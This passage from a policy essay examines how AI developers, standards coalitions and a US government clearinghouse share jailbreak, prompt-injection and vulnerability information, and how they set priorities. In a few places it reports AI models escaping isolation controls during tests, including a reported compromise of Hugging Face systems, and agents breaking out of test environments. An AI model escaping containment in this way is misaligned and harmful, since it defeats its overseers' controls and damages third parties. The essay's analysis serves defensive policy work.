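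Even the existing protection is temporary. A law approved on 2 September 2026 set it to expire on 11 December. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap spending bill, running to 19 March, that would extend the Act again. The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but it would give a cautious lawyer another reason to stop the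 sharing.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would create an exemption for AI. The risks it covers include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious risks to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Its definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying to copy a model's capabilities. This would remove most of the doubt about whether firms may discuss distillation by those four countries. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.

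The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of AI, if companies notify the Justice Department first. Supporters argue that no firm wants to spend an extra month on testing while its rivals launch. Critics suspect that the largest firms want to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

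On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Firms that reach the same view separately don't break Section 1, so the subscribers need to show that the four companies agreed. A lawyer might reasonably worry that private safety meetings would help the subscribers argue that they did.

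In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to produce and easier to correct than an exemption. But it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, or stop claims under state law, as Just Security points out in an article whose writers advised the bill's sponsors.

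The arguments against coordinated delays are much weaker when applied to sharing details of a jailbreak, which doesn't keep any product off the market. Congress could therefore protect the exchange of security information without deciding whether firms may slow down together. The July bill combines the two, so disagreement over coordinated delays may hold up the less controversial protection for sharing information.

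### A small group or a wide one?

A small group can act quickly and speak frankly. Its members can get to know the people who will receive a warning, and the lawyers have fewer companies to satisfy. It can also keep secrets more easily. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous jailbreak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 11% with six members (1 − 0.98⁶) and about 70% with 60.

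But a malicious user can still try a jailbreak that six developers have blocked on a seventh developer's model. SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Forum, and neither is any start-up. Smaller developers have fewer lawyers to approve informal exchanges and fewer researchers to find jailbreaks themselves. If large customers start to demand protection against known jailbreaks, the members' private collection of jailbreaks also gives them an advantage over other developers.

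Sometimes the organisation that needs a warning doesn't develop frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model's ability to do this falls within the Forum's capabilities of concern, but Hugging Face isn't a member, so a warning sent only to the other five firms would not have reached it.

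Most companies that use AI need to know what to change, but they don't need the working attack. Meserole gives an example of advice that anyone can safely publish, which is that for higher-risk uses, no single agent should be able to do all three of the following: read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. The EchoLeak attack depended on an assistant that could do all three. Outside researchers are harder to accommodate, because they may need the working attack to check whether a defence stops it. The Forum could admit a few of them under the same confidentiality rules as its members.

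Choosing an audience for each piece of information therefore makes more sense than sharing everything with the same members. A jailbreak that gets models to help with biological weapons might go only to developers whose models could provide serious help, whether or not they belong to the Forum. A description of how to block it could go to many more companies, and general advice about permissions could be public. In February the Forum announced a plan to include other frontier developers, which is a step in this direction. It was still working on the plan in May.

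Sharing jailbreaks more widely has limited benefit, though, because a developer can't repair every copy of a model once it has released the weights, and users can easily remove the model's training to refuse. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that by mid-2026 open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Blocking a jailbreak on every closed model may therefore deny attackers a new capability for only a few months. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix software that the models could attack.

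Governments have information that no developer has, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a joint government and industry centre to combine this information with what developers know, and notes that no established channel exists for biological risks. On 12 June, she writes, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. A standing channel could have given both sides the same test results before the decision. But developers may hesitate to report the next narrow jailbreak if they think doing so could take a product off the market for 18 days, so officials would need to say in advance what kinds of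 finding would lead them to act.

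## How do standards groups choose their subjects, and whose interests count?

Most companies will never see what the Frontier Model Forum's members tell one another, so they rely on public guidance. Companies that sell AI or security products write and pay for much of this guidance, often through coalitions. These coalitions choose subjects to work on but seldom rank risks. They offer no guidance on risks outside those subjects, however much harm those risks do.

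### How CoSAI decides

According to Adkins and Venables (2024), Google spent about a year assembling the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) before its launch in July 2024. The 13 other founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. CoSAI's charter (2024) covers security risks specific to AI systems, such as stolen models, poisoned training data and prompt injection. It excludes misinformation, bias, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing emails, which CoSAI classes as "content safety". OWASP, by contrast, ranks misinformation seventh on its list.

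The charter also named three of CoSAI's four current subjects, all but the design of secure AI agents, so the founders chose those three before CoSAI had rules for its technical committee. The supply chain subject extended Google's existing work on SLSA, a framework for recording how a piece of software was built. The charter calls the three subjects examples of what members could work on together, but doesn't explain why they came ahead of others, such as prompt injection.

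Later subjects go through a formal process. CoSAI (2024) set it out in August 2024 and updated it in October 2025:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which subjects to work on | The governing board |
| The plan of work for each subject | The technical steering committee, together with the board |
| Changes to a subject's scope | Any contributor to that subject may propose them to the committee |
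| Approval of a finished paper | The contributors agree, the committee votes, and then the board approves |

Anyone can contribute to CoSAI for free, and it drafts in public. For most decisions it uses "lazy consensus", which means a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. For a major change, the authors should allow at least seven working days for comments. Finished papers need a formal vote, after the committee and the board have had five days to review them.

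Sponsors control the first decision in the table. Each sponsor has one vote on the board, whatever it pays. The technical committee also has one vote, which it must give to a member who doesn't represent a sponsor, and this is the only board vote outsiders have. Every premier or founding sponsor may also take a seat on the committee, and CoSAI had ten premier sponsors in January 2026. Outsiders get at most one committee seat for each of the four subjects.

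CoSAI's *Join Us* page invites sponsors to "guide CoSAI's agenda" from the board. A premier sponsor pays $70,000 a year. Other companies pay between $2,600, for those with fewer than ten employees, and $31,500, for those with 2,000 or more. The smallest firms therefore get the same board vote as Google for a fraction of the price, which is fairer than in many industry groups. But a firm with nine employees pays about $289 per employee, while one with 2,000 pays less than $16. The smaller firm would also have to spare somebody to attend the meetings.

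In June 2025 CoSAI added its fourth subject, secure design for AI agents. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) attributes the choice to agents becoming more capable and more common. The announcement doesn't compare agents with any other candidate, so outsiders can't tell what the board passed over. Still, OWASP's later work supports the choice. OWASP published a separate list for agents six months later and has since moved excessive agency up its main list.

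### What the agent group produced

The new group's best-known product is CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which the board approved on 8 January. MCP is a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools and data, so that a company doesn't have to build a separate connection for each one. Anthropic, a CoSAI sponsor, developed it with open-source programmers. An MCP server is a program that offers the model tools, such as one that searches a customer database.

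The paper sorts the threats into twelve categories:

| Categories | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity; access control | A server doesn't know who is asking, or lets them do too much |
| Input checks; separating data from instructions | A malicious command or prompt injection gets through |
| Data protection; integrity checks | Confidential data leaks, or an attacker substitutes a fake tool |
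| Network sessions; network isolation | Someone intercepts a message or reaches a server meant to be private |
| Trust and privilege design | A developer builds an overly powerful tool and counts on the model to use it safely |
| Resource limits | An attacker runs up a huge bill |
| Supply chain | A component is compromised, or staff run a server that nobody approved |
| Logging | Nobody can trace what an agent did |

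It also divides individual threats by how new they are. Seven come from MCP's design, eight are familiar threats that work differently or do more damage with MCP, and 19 are conventional. These add up to 34, though CoSAI puts the total at nearly forty. One of the seven is tool poisoning, in which an attacker alters a tool's description so that the model trusts or misuses the tool.

These tiers don't show which threats are most dangerous. In one real case from the paper, the work-management company Asana's MCP server failed to keep customers' data apart, which affected up to 1,000 businesses. Poor separation between customers is an old problem, and the paper puts it in the middle tier along with prompt injection. CoSAI leaves each security team to set priorities for its own systems. That makes sense, because a server on one programmer's laptop has different weaknesses from one that thousands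 of customers share, but it doesn't help a team that hoped to learn what to fix first.

### MOSAIC and the Open Secure AI Alliance

CoSAI's founders complained in 2024 that developers faced a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. Less than two years later, on 21 April 2026, CoSAI helped form another group with the same complaint, MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), at an invitation-only forum near Washington. Its co-founders were OWASP, NIST and four more bodies that write guidance or teach security. MOSAIC launched publicly on 18 May.

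SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. MOSAIC's members therefore plan to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "risk" and "safety", and to tell one another what they are working on. OWASP's AI Exchange has also built a shared taxonomy that links matching terms and defences across the existing standards, so someone who finds a defence in one document can look up its counterparts in the others.

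This should save defenders some time, but it won't give them common priorities, because two organisations can define prompt injection identically and still disagree about whether it matters more than data leaks. The evidence that conflicting advice causes harm is also weak. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches directly linked to such gaps. But those figures measure a skills shortage, which could exist even if all the guidance agreed.

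MOSAIC has published little about its governance. In April its members said they would follow OWASP's principles of openness, fairness and integrity, but had yet to agree on how to admit new members. The launch announcement, CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), promises working groups and common definitions but gives no voting rules. The lack of voting rules may not matter much while the group only compares documents, but it will matter if members disagree about a definition that makes one of their standards look out of date.

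The Open Secure AI Alliance started with a more definite position. Nvidia announced it in July 2026 to develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents, and it had more than 120 members by 4 August. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need open models, which they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. It also asks governments to avoid blanket restrictions on open frontier systems. HotHardware noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were not among the founding partners.

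Nvidia's main evidence is the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI tools couldn't distinguish it from an attacker and blocked some of the work. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The case is a good example of a need that developers of closed models might overlook. But Nvidia also sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves. A single case also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

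Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" that one company, Nvidia, largely directed the Alliance. In early September Nvidia moved it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The move should reassure Nvidia's competitors, who can now contribute without working for a rival's project. But it doesn't make the Alliance neutral about open models, because the Linux Foundation was a founding partner and explained its decision to join in the article *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*.

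The Alliance invites public comment on its first big proposal, a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses, which was drafted by a working group that included Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. But the Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, names no board and doesn't explain who will decide which comments to accept or what to work on next. Although CoSAI has powerful sponsors, it has published far more about how it makes decisions.

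### Three priorities for governments

The essay on the OECD's AI policy site is aimed at governments as well as companies. Its three priorities are prompt injection, secure AI agents and model poisoning. Its reasons for choosing them mostly concern harm that spreads between organisations or countries.

For prompt injection, *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* cites evidence that some attacks that work on one model also work on others. It calls on researchers to study why these attacks transfer and to test defences against attackers who adapt. Blocking known phrases isn't enough. For agents, it notes that memory, tools and permissions each give attackers a new way in. In March 2026, Banco Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking system, so agents' mistakes can now move real money.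 National cybersecurity agencies already know a lot about permissions and connected tools, and could adapt that knowledge to agents. For poisoning, the paper cites how easily tainted data spreads and how hard the damage still is to detect.

These are sensible reasons for working together, but the evidence for the order of importance is weaker. The essay supports its first priority with the claim that OWASP ranks prompt injection among the "most prevalent" AI security risks, but OWASP's ranking comes mainly from a vote and doesn't measure prevalence.

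The essay, OWASP and CoSAI point to the same risks, but the groups borrow from one another. In March 2025, Rob van der Veer told OWASP's board that CoSAI had unanimously offered OWASP a seat on its technical committee, the first for a non-sponsor (*CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer, 2025). He also founded OWASP's AI Exchange, which convened the meeting where MOSAIC began. These contacts help the groups avoid duplicating work, but they also make the groups' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never conferred.

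### The dispute over attack protection

OWASP's list for web applications is the clearest test of whether a vendor can influence shared priorities. In April 2017, OWASP published a draft with a new entry called "insufficient attack protection". The entry said most applications couldn't detect, prevent or respond to attacks, and suggested several kinds of tool that could, including runtime application self-protection, which is software that runs inside an application and blocks attacks as they happen.

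The suggestion had come from Contrast Security, which sold such software and whose co-founder had helped create the OWASP list. Critics said the entry would work as an advertisement. Many companies treat the list as a checklist, so a company without such software could have failed an audit. Others objected that the entry didn't belong on the list regardless of who profited, because lacking an extra defence is different from having a flaw in the application.

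The entry had some merit. An application that fails to detect thousands of attempted break-ins is less safe than one that raises an alarm, and the draft also mentioned a free OWASP tool. But OWASP had given little evidence that the problem belonged among the ten most important, and readers couldn't easily separate the security argument from the commercial one.

OWASP dropped the entry, along with another new one on poorly protected programming interfaces. New leaders took over the project, asked again for data and discussed changes publicly on GitHub. They also surveyed more than 500 people in the industry. Eight entries in the final list, published that November, came from the data and two from the survey. One of the two was insufficient logging and monitoring, which partly overlaps with the rejected entry. Security companies sell logging and monitoring products too, but this time hundreds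 of people had been able to choose the entry from a range of options.

The new process reduced one vendor's influence but still relied on vendors. Most of the data came from more than 40 submissions by firms that specialise in application security, so the data may still understate weaknesses that no firm sells a test for.

CoSAI's MCP paper raises a similar question. It says that organisations must run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that protect code and data even from whoever operates the machine. The paper gives Intel's version as an example, and one of the group's four leads works for Intel. This doesn't show that Intel pushed for the recommendation, and the paper also names the version made by AMD, Intel's main competitor, and warns that the technology can't correct flaws in the code it protects. But "must" is a strong word for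 a small firm that wants to connect an assistant to its calendar. Such a firm would probably gain more from restricting what the assistant can do.

One of the paper's three editors and two of its contributors worked at Anthropic, but this seems to have softened the paper less than a critic might have feared. The paper traces seven threats to the design of Anthropic's own protocol and criticises the common practice of letting users switch off the prompt that asks them to approve an agent's action.

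### Who is missing?

The MCP paper lists 28 leads, editors and contributors. Six work for IBM, and Anthropic and Dell have three each. Two list no employer, and none lists a university, a public agency or a group that represents users. A few, including one of the leads, come from small companies that sell security or advice. A dentist's office or a small charity that relies on somebody else's AI agent has no such representative.

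The cost of taking part can keep such organisations away even when together they have the most to gain. Suppose (the figures are invented) that CoSAI has 20 sponsors and must choose between two guides. One, on securing large systems of agents, would save each sponsor $1 million, or $20 million in all. The other, on safe settings for small businesses, would save each of 50,000 businesses $1,000, or $50 million. If the sponsors vote for their own savings, the first guide gets all 20 votes. No small business has a reason to join and object, because membership would cost at least $2,600 and the business could save only $1,000. A trade association could join for $1,300 to represent them all, but it would have only one vote.

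Many open-source maintainers, the programmers who look after freely shared software, are volunteers. They can comment on CoSAI's drafts for free, but doing so takes time away from their own code. The MCP paper says that organisations developing MCP servers must supply cryptographic signatures and an inventory of components for all their code. A large company can assign that work to a team, while a volunteer may have to do it at the weekend, for software that the company uses without paying. CoSAI did consult the community that maintains MCP itself, though that community doesn't represent everyone who has written a server.

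Users of AI products have the least say. CoSAI's exclusion of misinformation is defensible, but it means that CoSAI doesn't address the problem of someone who has lost money because of a false answer, and neither its board nor its technical committee reserves a seat for users. The committee's newer members are OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched. They widen the range of professional opinion, but they represent people who build and secure technology much more than people who only use it.

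OWASP's AI list mostly reflects the views of security practitioners, and surveys suggest that a different group of voters would produce a different list. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, chief executives named fraud and phishing as their greatest cyber risk, followed by AI vulnerabilities. Heads of security put ransomware first and supply chain disruption second. The two groups often work for similar companies and face similar attackers, but a chief executive may think first of stolen money, while a head of security has to get the systems running again.

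Practitioners sometimes look beyond their own convenience when they vote. In OWASP's 2017 survey, their first choice was the exposure of private information, which hurts users more than it hurts most security teams. OWASP didn't give it a separate entry because the list already had one on sensitive data. The vote suggests that experts may represent absent people fairly well when they can see the harm and consider it their job to prevent it. They are less likely to represent those whose problems they rarely see, such as businesses too small to employ a security team.

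### Does openness make up for it?

Vendors can reply that nobody else knows enough to do this work. People who run a widely used AI service see attacks that a university or consumer group would only read about later. Anthropic's engineers know why MCP works as it does and can judge whether a proposed fix would break existing software. A committee that excluded everyone with a commercial interest might be impartial but still reach the wrong conclusions. Vendors can also argue that public drafts let others catch self-interest, as happened in 2017.

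The MCP paper supports the first half of this reply. It distinguishes poisoned tool descriptions from malicious text in the data those tools retrieve. This distinction affects which defence a company needs, and it would be hard to make without knowing the protocol well. But vendors' knowledge of how an attack works is a much weaker reason to let them choose the subject than to let them write the guidance, because the choice of subject also depends on who gets hurt and how badly.

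The second half holds for conspicuous cases. In 2017 the suspect entry was one of ten on a famous list, its link to a product was easy to explain, and many readers knew enough to object. A recommendation deep in a long technical paper gets less scrutiny, especially if only the technical committee and the board review the final version and they have five days to do it. Public comment is also better at correcting bad entries than at adding missing ones. A reader who dislikes CoSAI's advice on processors can propose a change to the text, but a small business that needs a guide to safe settings has no draft to comment on until the board commissions one.

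## How does a national clearinghouse rank the flaws that AI finds?

By 13 November 2026, software makers and researchers had disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. That is about 315 a day. Microsoft alone issued a record 622 fixes in one month. An administrator who spent ten minutes reading about each fix would need more than 100 hours.

The total includes every disclosed flaw, whether a person or an AI model found it, so it doesn't measure how much of the rise is due to AI. It also doesn't mean that software has become twice as dangerous, because many of these flaws had probably been there for years, and the software's owners can repair them only once somebody finds them. But Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, so owners have less time to repair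 it.

AI has made flaws cheap to find, but someone still has to confirm that each one is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a small software project has 40 hours a week for security. Checking a report takes two hours and repairing a real flaw takes eight:

| | Reports a week | Real flaws | Hours to check | Hours to repair |
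|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Many poor AI reports | 50 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Many accurate AI reports | 50 | 40 | 100 | 320 |

Before AI, the team could deal with every report. When it gets many poor reports, it has time to check and repair only about two real flaws a week. Accurate reports raise that to about four, but another 36 then go unrepaired every week. Better AI therefore makes the team more productive, but also makes its choice of flaws more important. Security vendors increasingly use AI to propose fixes, which should reduce the hours in the last column, though someone still has to review and release the fixes.

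### What the order requires

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The text in the Federal Register gives it four jobs:

- coordinate the search for flaws, so that participants don't all scan the same software
- find flaws and confirm that they are real
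- decide which repairs come first, and coordinate them
- coordinate the distribution of patches.

The order doesn't define an urgent flaw or explain how to compare, say, a flaw that threatens bank accounts with one that threatens a water supply.

The order also affects who can search for flaws first. Developers of the AI models with the most advanced cyber capabilities can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other trusted partners. They can also choose to work with the government to select those partners. This early access helps only if flaws are fixed as quickly as they are found.

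### From a report to a patch

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July and described it as already running. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Few of the private participants are known. Anthropic has said it would take part, but Cybersecurity Dive noted at the launch that the administration hadn't named the companies involved. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were included but didn't name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

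Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free library that reads image files and is part of software that hospitals run. She can report it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which is run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone else has reported it. An editor at the Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would then use automation and AI to prioritise reports for CERT/CC, which may arrange coordinated disclosure. This means telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details later, usually once there is a fix, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak.

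A senior official told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers works on which flaws to fix first, and on how to fix them in a way that reduces the risk to the companies that have to apply the fixes. The hospitals should then receive the patch, or advice on what to do without one. In July the administrators were still building a system for passing details to the people who need them without leaks. Published accounts don't explain how the engineers and CERT/CC's analysts divide the work.

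Software therefore determines which reports the analysts see first, and people decide which flaws to repair first. The criteria for these choices don't appear to be public. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had begun to "intake and prioritize" flaws from across industries, but didn't explain how. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, called the launch "light on how it actually works".

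The nearest published guidance is a directive for the government's own systems, which CISA issued after the June order. It encourages civilian agencies to prioritise repairs by demonstrable risk and exploitability, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of the issues most likely to affect critical systems. CERT/CC could also apply its own decision tree, SSVC. Either approach would be reasonable, but no announcement commits Gold Eagle to either.

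The choice of criteria could easily change which flaw comes first. Suppose the engineers can arrange only one repair this week. Flaw A is in a library that 5,000 companies use, each with a 0.2% chance of losing $100,000, so the total expected loss is $1 million. Flaw B is in the control systems of 20 water utilities, each with a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $2 million and leave a town without clean water, so the expected financial loss is $400,000. A clearinghouse that ranked flaws by expected financial loss would start with A, and one that put public safety first would probably start with B. Housing Gold Eagle in the Treasury might lead it to give more weight to financial losses, though there is no evidence that it has. Publishing general criteria would let outsiders judge whether it has, and would reveal little to attackers, since CERT/CC's decision tree is already public.

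The automated selection deserves at least as much attention, because a person may never read a report that the software puts near the bottom. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 100 of them describe dangerous flaws. The software correctly marks 90 of the 100 as urgent, but also marks 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so the analysts have 585 urgent reports. If they have time for only 200 and choose at random, they will see about 31 of the dangerous flaws. To find most of them, the analysts would need the software to also rank the urgent reports well.

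Duplicate reports could help a clearinghouse rank flaws. If 25 researchers search a program with similar AI tools, and 20 find one flaw while only one finds another, attackers will probably find the first flaw sooner. Suppose each attacker has the same chance of finding each flaw as a researcher, 80% for the first and 4% for the second. The chance that at least one of five attackers finds it is then above 99.9% for the first flaw (1 − 0.2⁵) and about 18% for the second (1 − 0.96⁵). Real attackers may search differently, so these figures are only a rough guide. A clearinghouse that receives reports from many researchers can see this pattern when a single maintainer might not, so it should record how many people found each flaw before it merges their reports. Dividing up the scanning saves effort but removes some of this evidence, because fewer people search the same program.

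### What specialists thought it could do well

A month after the launch, security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive they had serious doubts about coordinating scans, which is half of Gold Eagle's job. Katie Moussouris, whose company, Luta Security, advises organisations on handling reports of flaws, said that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like and report directly to the maintainers. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

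Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That change would move the invented project above from the second row of the table to the third, where the team spends less time checking flaws than repairing them. Moussouris saw more value in validation, provided that Gold Eagle did it before a report reached a maintainer, removed duplicates and sent the fix to everyone affected.

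The specialists were most hopeful about the last stage, telling people which patches matter. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, and few software makers do. It could use that knowledge to tell developers what to repair first and to help infrastructure operators apply the patch or, if they can't, reduce the risk another way. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, also saw particular value for local governments and other small operators that lack the resources to identify new flaws themselves.

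This seems right, since the government has an advantage here that a private coordinator can't easily copy. But advice about patches can't help until a patch exists, and the security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. Until then, the most useful advice may be to disconnect a system or restrict who can reach it.

Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Most people who find flaws will still tell the software's maker first, so Gold Eagle will see only a small share of them. Lorenc saw it as a place to take flaws that need national coordination. A shortage of analysts would then do less damage, because Gold Eagle could concentrate on flaws that affect many makers at once or that a maker has ignored.

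A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects. Gold Eagle could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting working attack code once the software's maker has it, and by keeping the most dangerous details offline. This risk is much greater for a clearinghouse that collects every flaw than for one that takes only those needing national coordination.

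Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, went further, saying there was "no need for the government to step in" because the private sector was already doing a good job. Several of these critics work in the same market. Corridor secures code written with AI, Chainguard runs its own coordination system, and Luta Security sells advice on disclosure. Their commercial interests don't make them wrong, and Lorenc said he hoped the industry's efforts would work harmoniously with Gold Eagle. But if the government stayed out, companies that can pay for these services would suffer less than a town's water utility would.

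Even if Gold Eagle sets good priorities, some organisations may be unable to act on them. Luta Security argues in *Gold Eagle*, its response to the launch, that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for this work. A ranked queue keeps a hospital's engineers from wasting time on minor flaws, but the hospital still needs engineers to install the patches.

### CISA and the new task force

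Stamos also objected that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws. He wanted the administration to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry. In May, before the order, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who said staff cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with. Two other sources said CISA had taken a secondary role in the response to Mythos and similar models.

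The Treasury has a leading role partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and neither with the Treasury. Running intake through CERT/CC's platform keeps some of that trust. CISA said in August that it was helping to run Gold Eagle and the clearinghouse would supplement existing private and community efforts rather than replace them.

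On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may still be advising in private, but a power company with a flaw to report must now choose between the Treasury, CISA, CERT/CC and the task force based only on what it knows.

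The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

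Incident reports would help rank flaws as well as count incidents. Evidence of a real attack can raise a flaw's priority, so a bank that conceals an attack may keep the flaw low on other organisations' lists. Late disclosure does similar harm. Constantin reports a series of cases in which agents broke out of their test environments, which OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

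Legal fears also affect Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former head of security at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had little detail about how the government would protect them if they voluntarily reported a flaw. They may be especially reluctant to report one that has no fix. The clearinghouse relies on the 2015 information-sharing law for liability protection, and a senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

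By early December, the government appeared to have published no results from Gold Eagle, such as how many flaws it had received, confirmed or helped to repair. In August, Moussouris had urged it to establish a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of reports received would be a poor measure, because it would rise with the surge in AI reports even if nobody repaired anything. The time between when a flaw is reported and when a patch is installed would be much better, especially if Gold Eagle compared it with the time for similar flaws reported through other channels.

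### Who repairs open-source software?

Gold Eagle focuses heavily on open-source software, which many critical systems contain. Industry had already started to address flaws in this software. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. Chainguard launched Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. The Open Secure AI Alliance is developing tools for finding flaws, judging whether attackers could exploit them and managing patches.

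These coalitions can get engineers from large software users to work on code they depend on, which does more to get flaws fixed than another list would. They also let firms that depend on the same library agree on who will write the patch. But members will care most about the software they use themselves. A library that matters mainly to rural hospitals might get little attention from a bank and a networking company. Gold Eagle could help by looking for such gaps.

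Having several coordinators also creates a new kind of duplication. If a researcher reports a flaw to Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle, a volunteer maintainer could get three messages about it, each with a different level of urgency. Lorenc expects that each flaw will have "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". The coordinators could go further and agree that whichever contacts a maintainer first handles that flaw for all of them. They would only need to share enough information to recognise duplicates, so no single database would have to hold every detail.

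Anthropic's scanner sends unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who opt in. Maintainers learn of real flaws sooner, but they also have to deal with false reports. Suppose the scanner finds 20 apparent flaws in a project, of which 15 are real, and each takes two hours to check. If someone removed the false reports first, the maintainer would spend 30 hours checking. Without a review, the maintainer spends 40 hours but can start at once.

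A company with paid maintainers might accept ten extra hours of work to avoid a delay of several weeks. A volunteer with five hours a week has much less reason to, since checking all 20 reports would take eight weeks anyway. Asking maintainers to opt in is therefore fairer than sending everyone many reports. But the reports then go to projects with time to handle them, which may not be the projects whose flaws would do the most harm. For a widely used library with one tired maintainer, a reviewed report with a tested repair would be far more useful, and Gold Eagle's engineers or a coalition could supply it.

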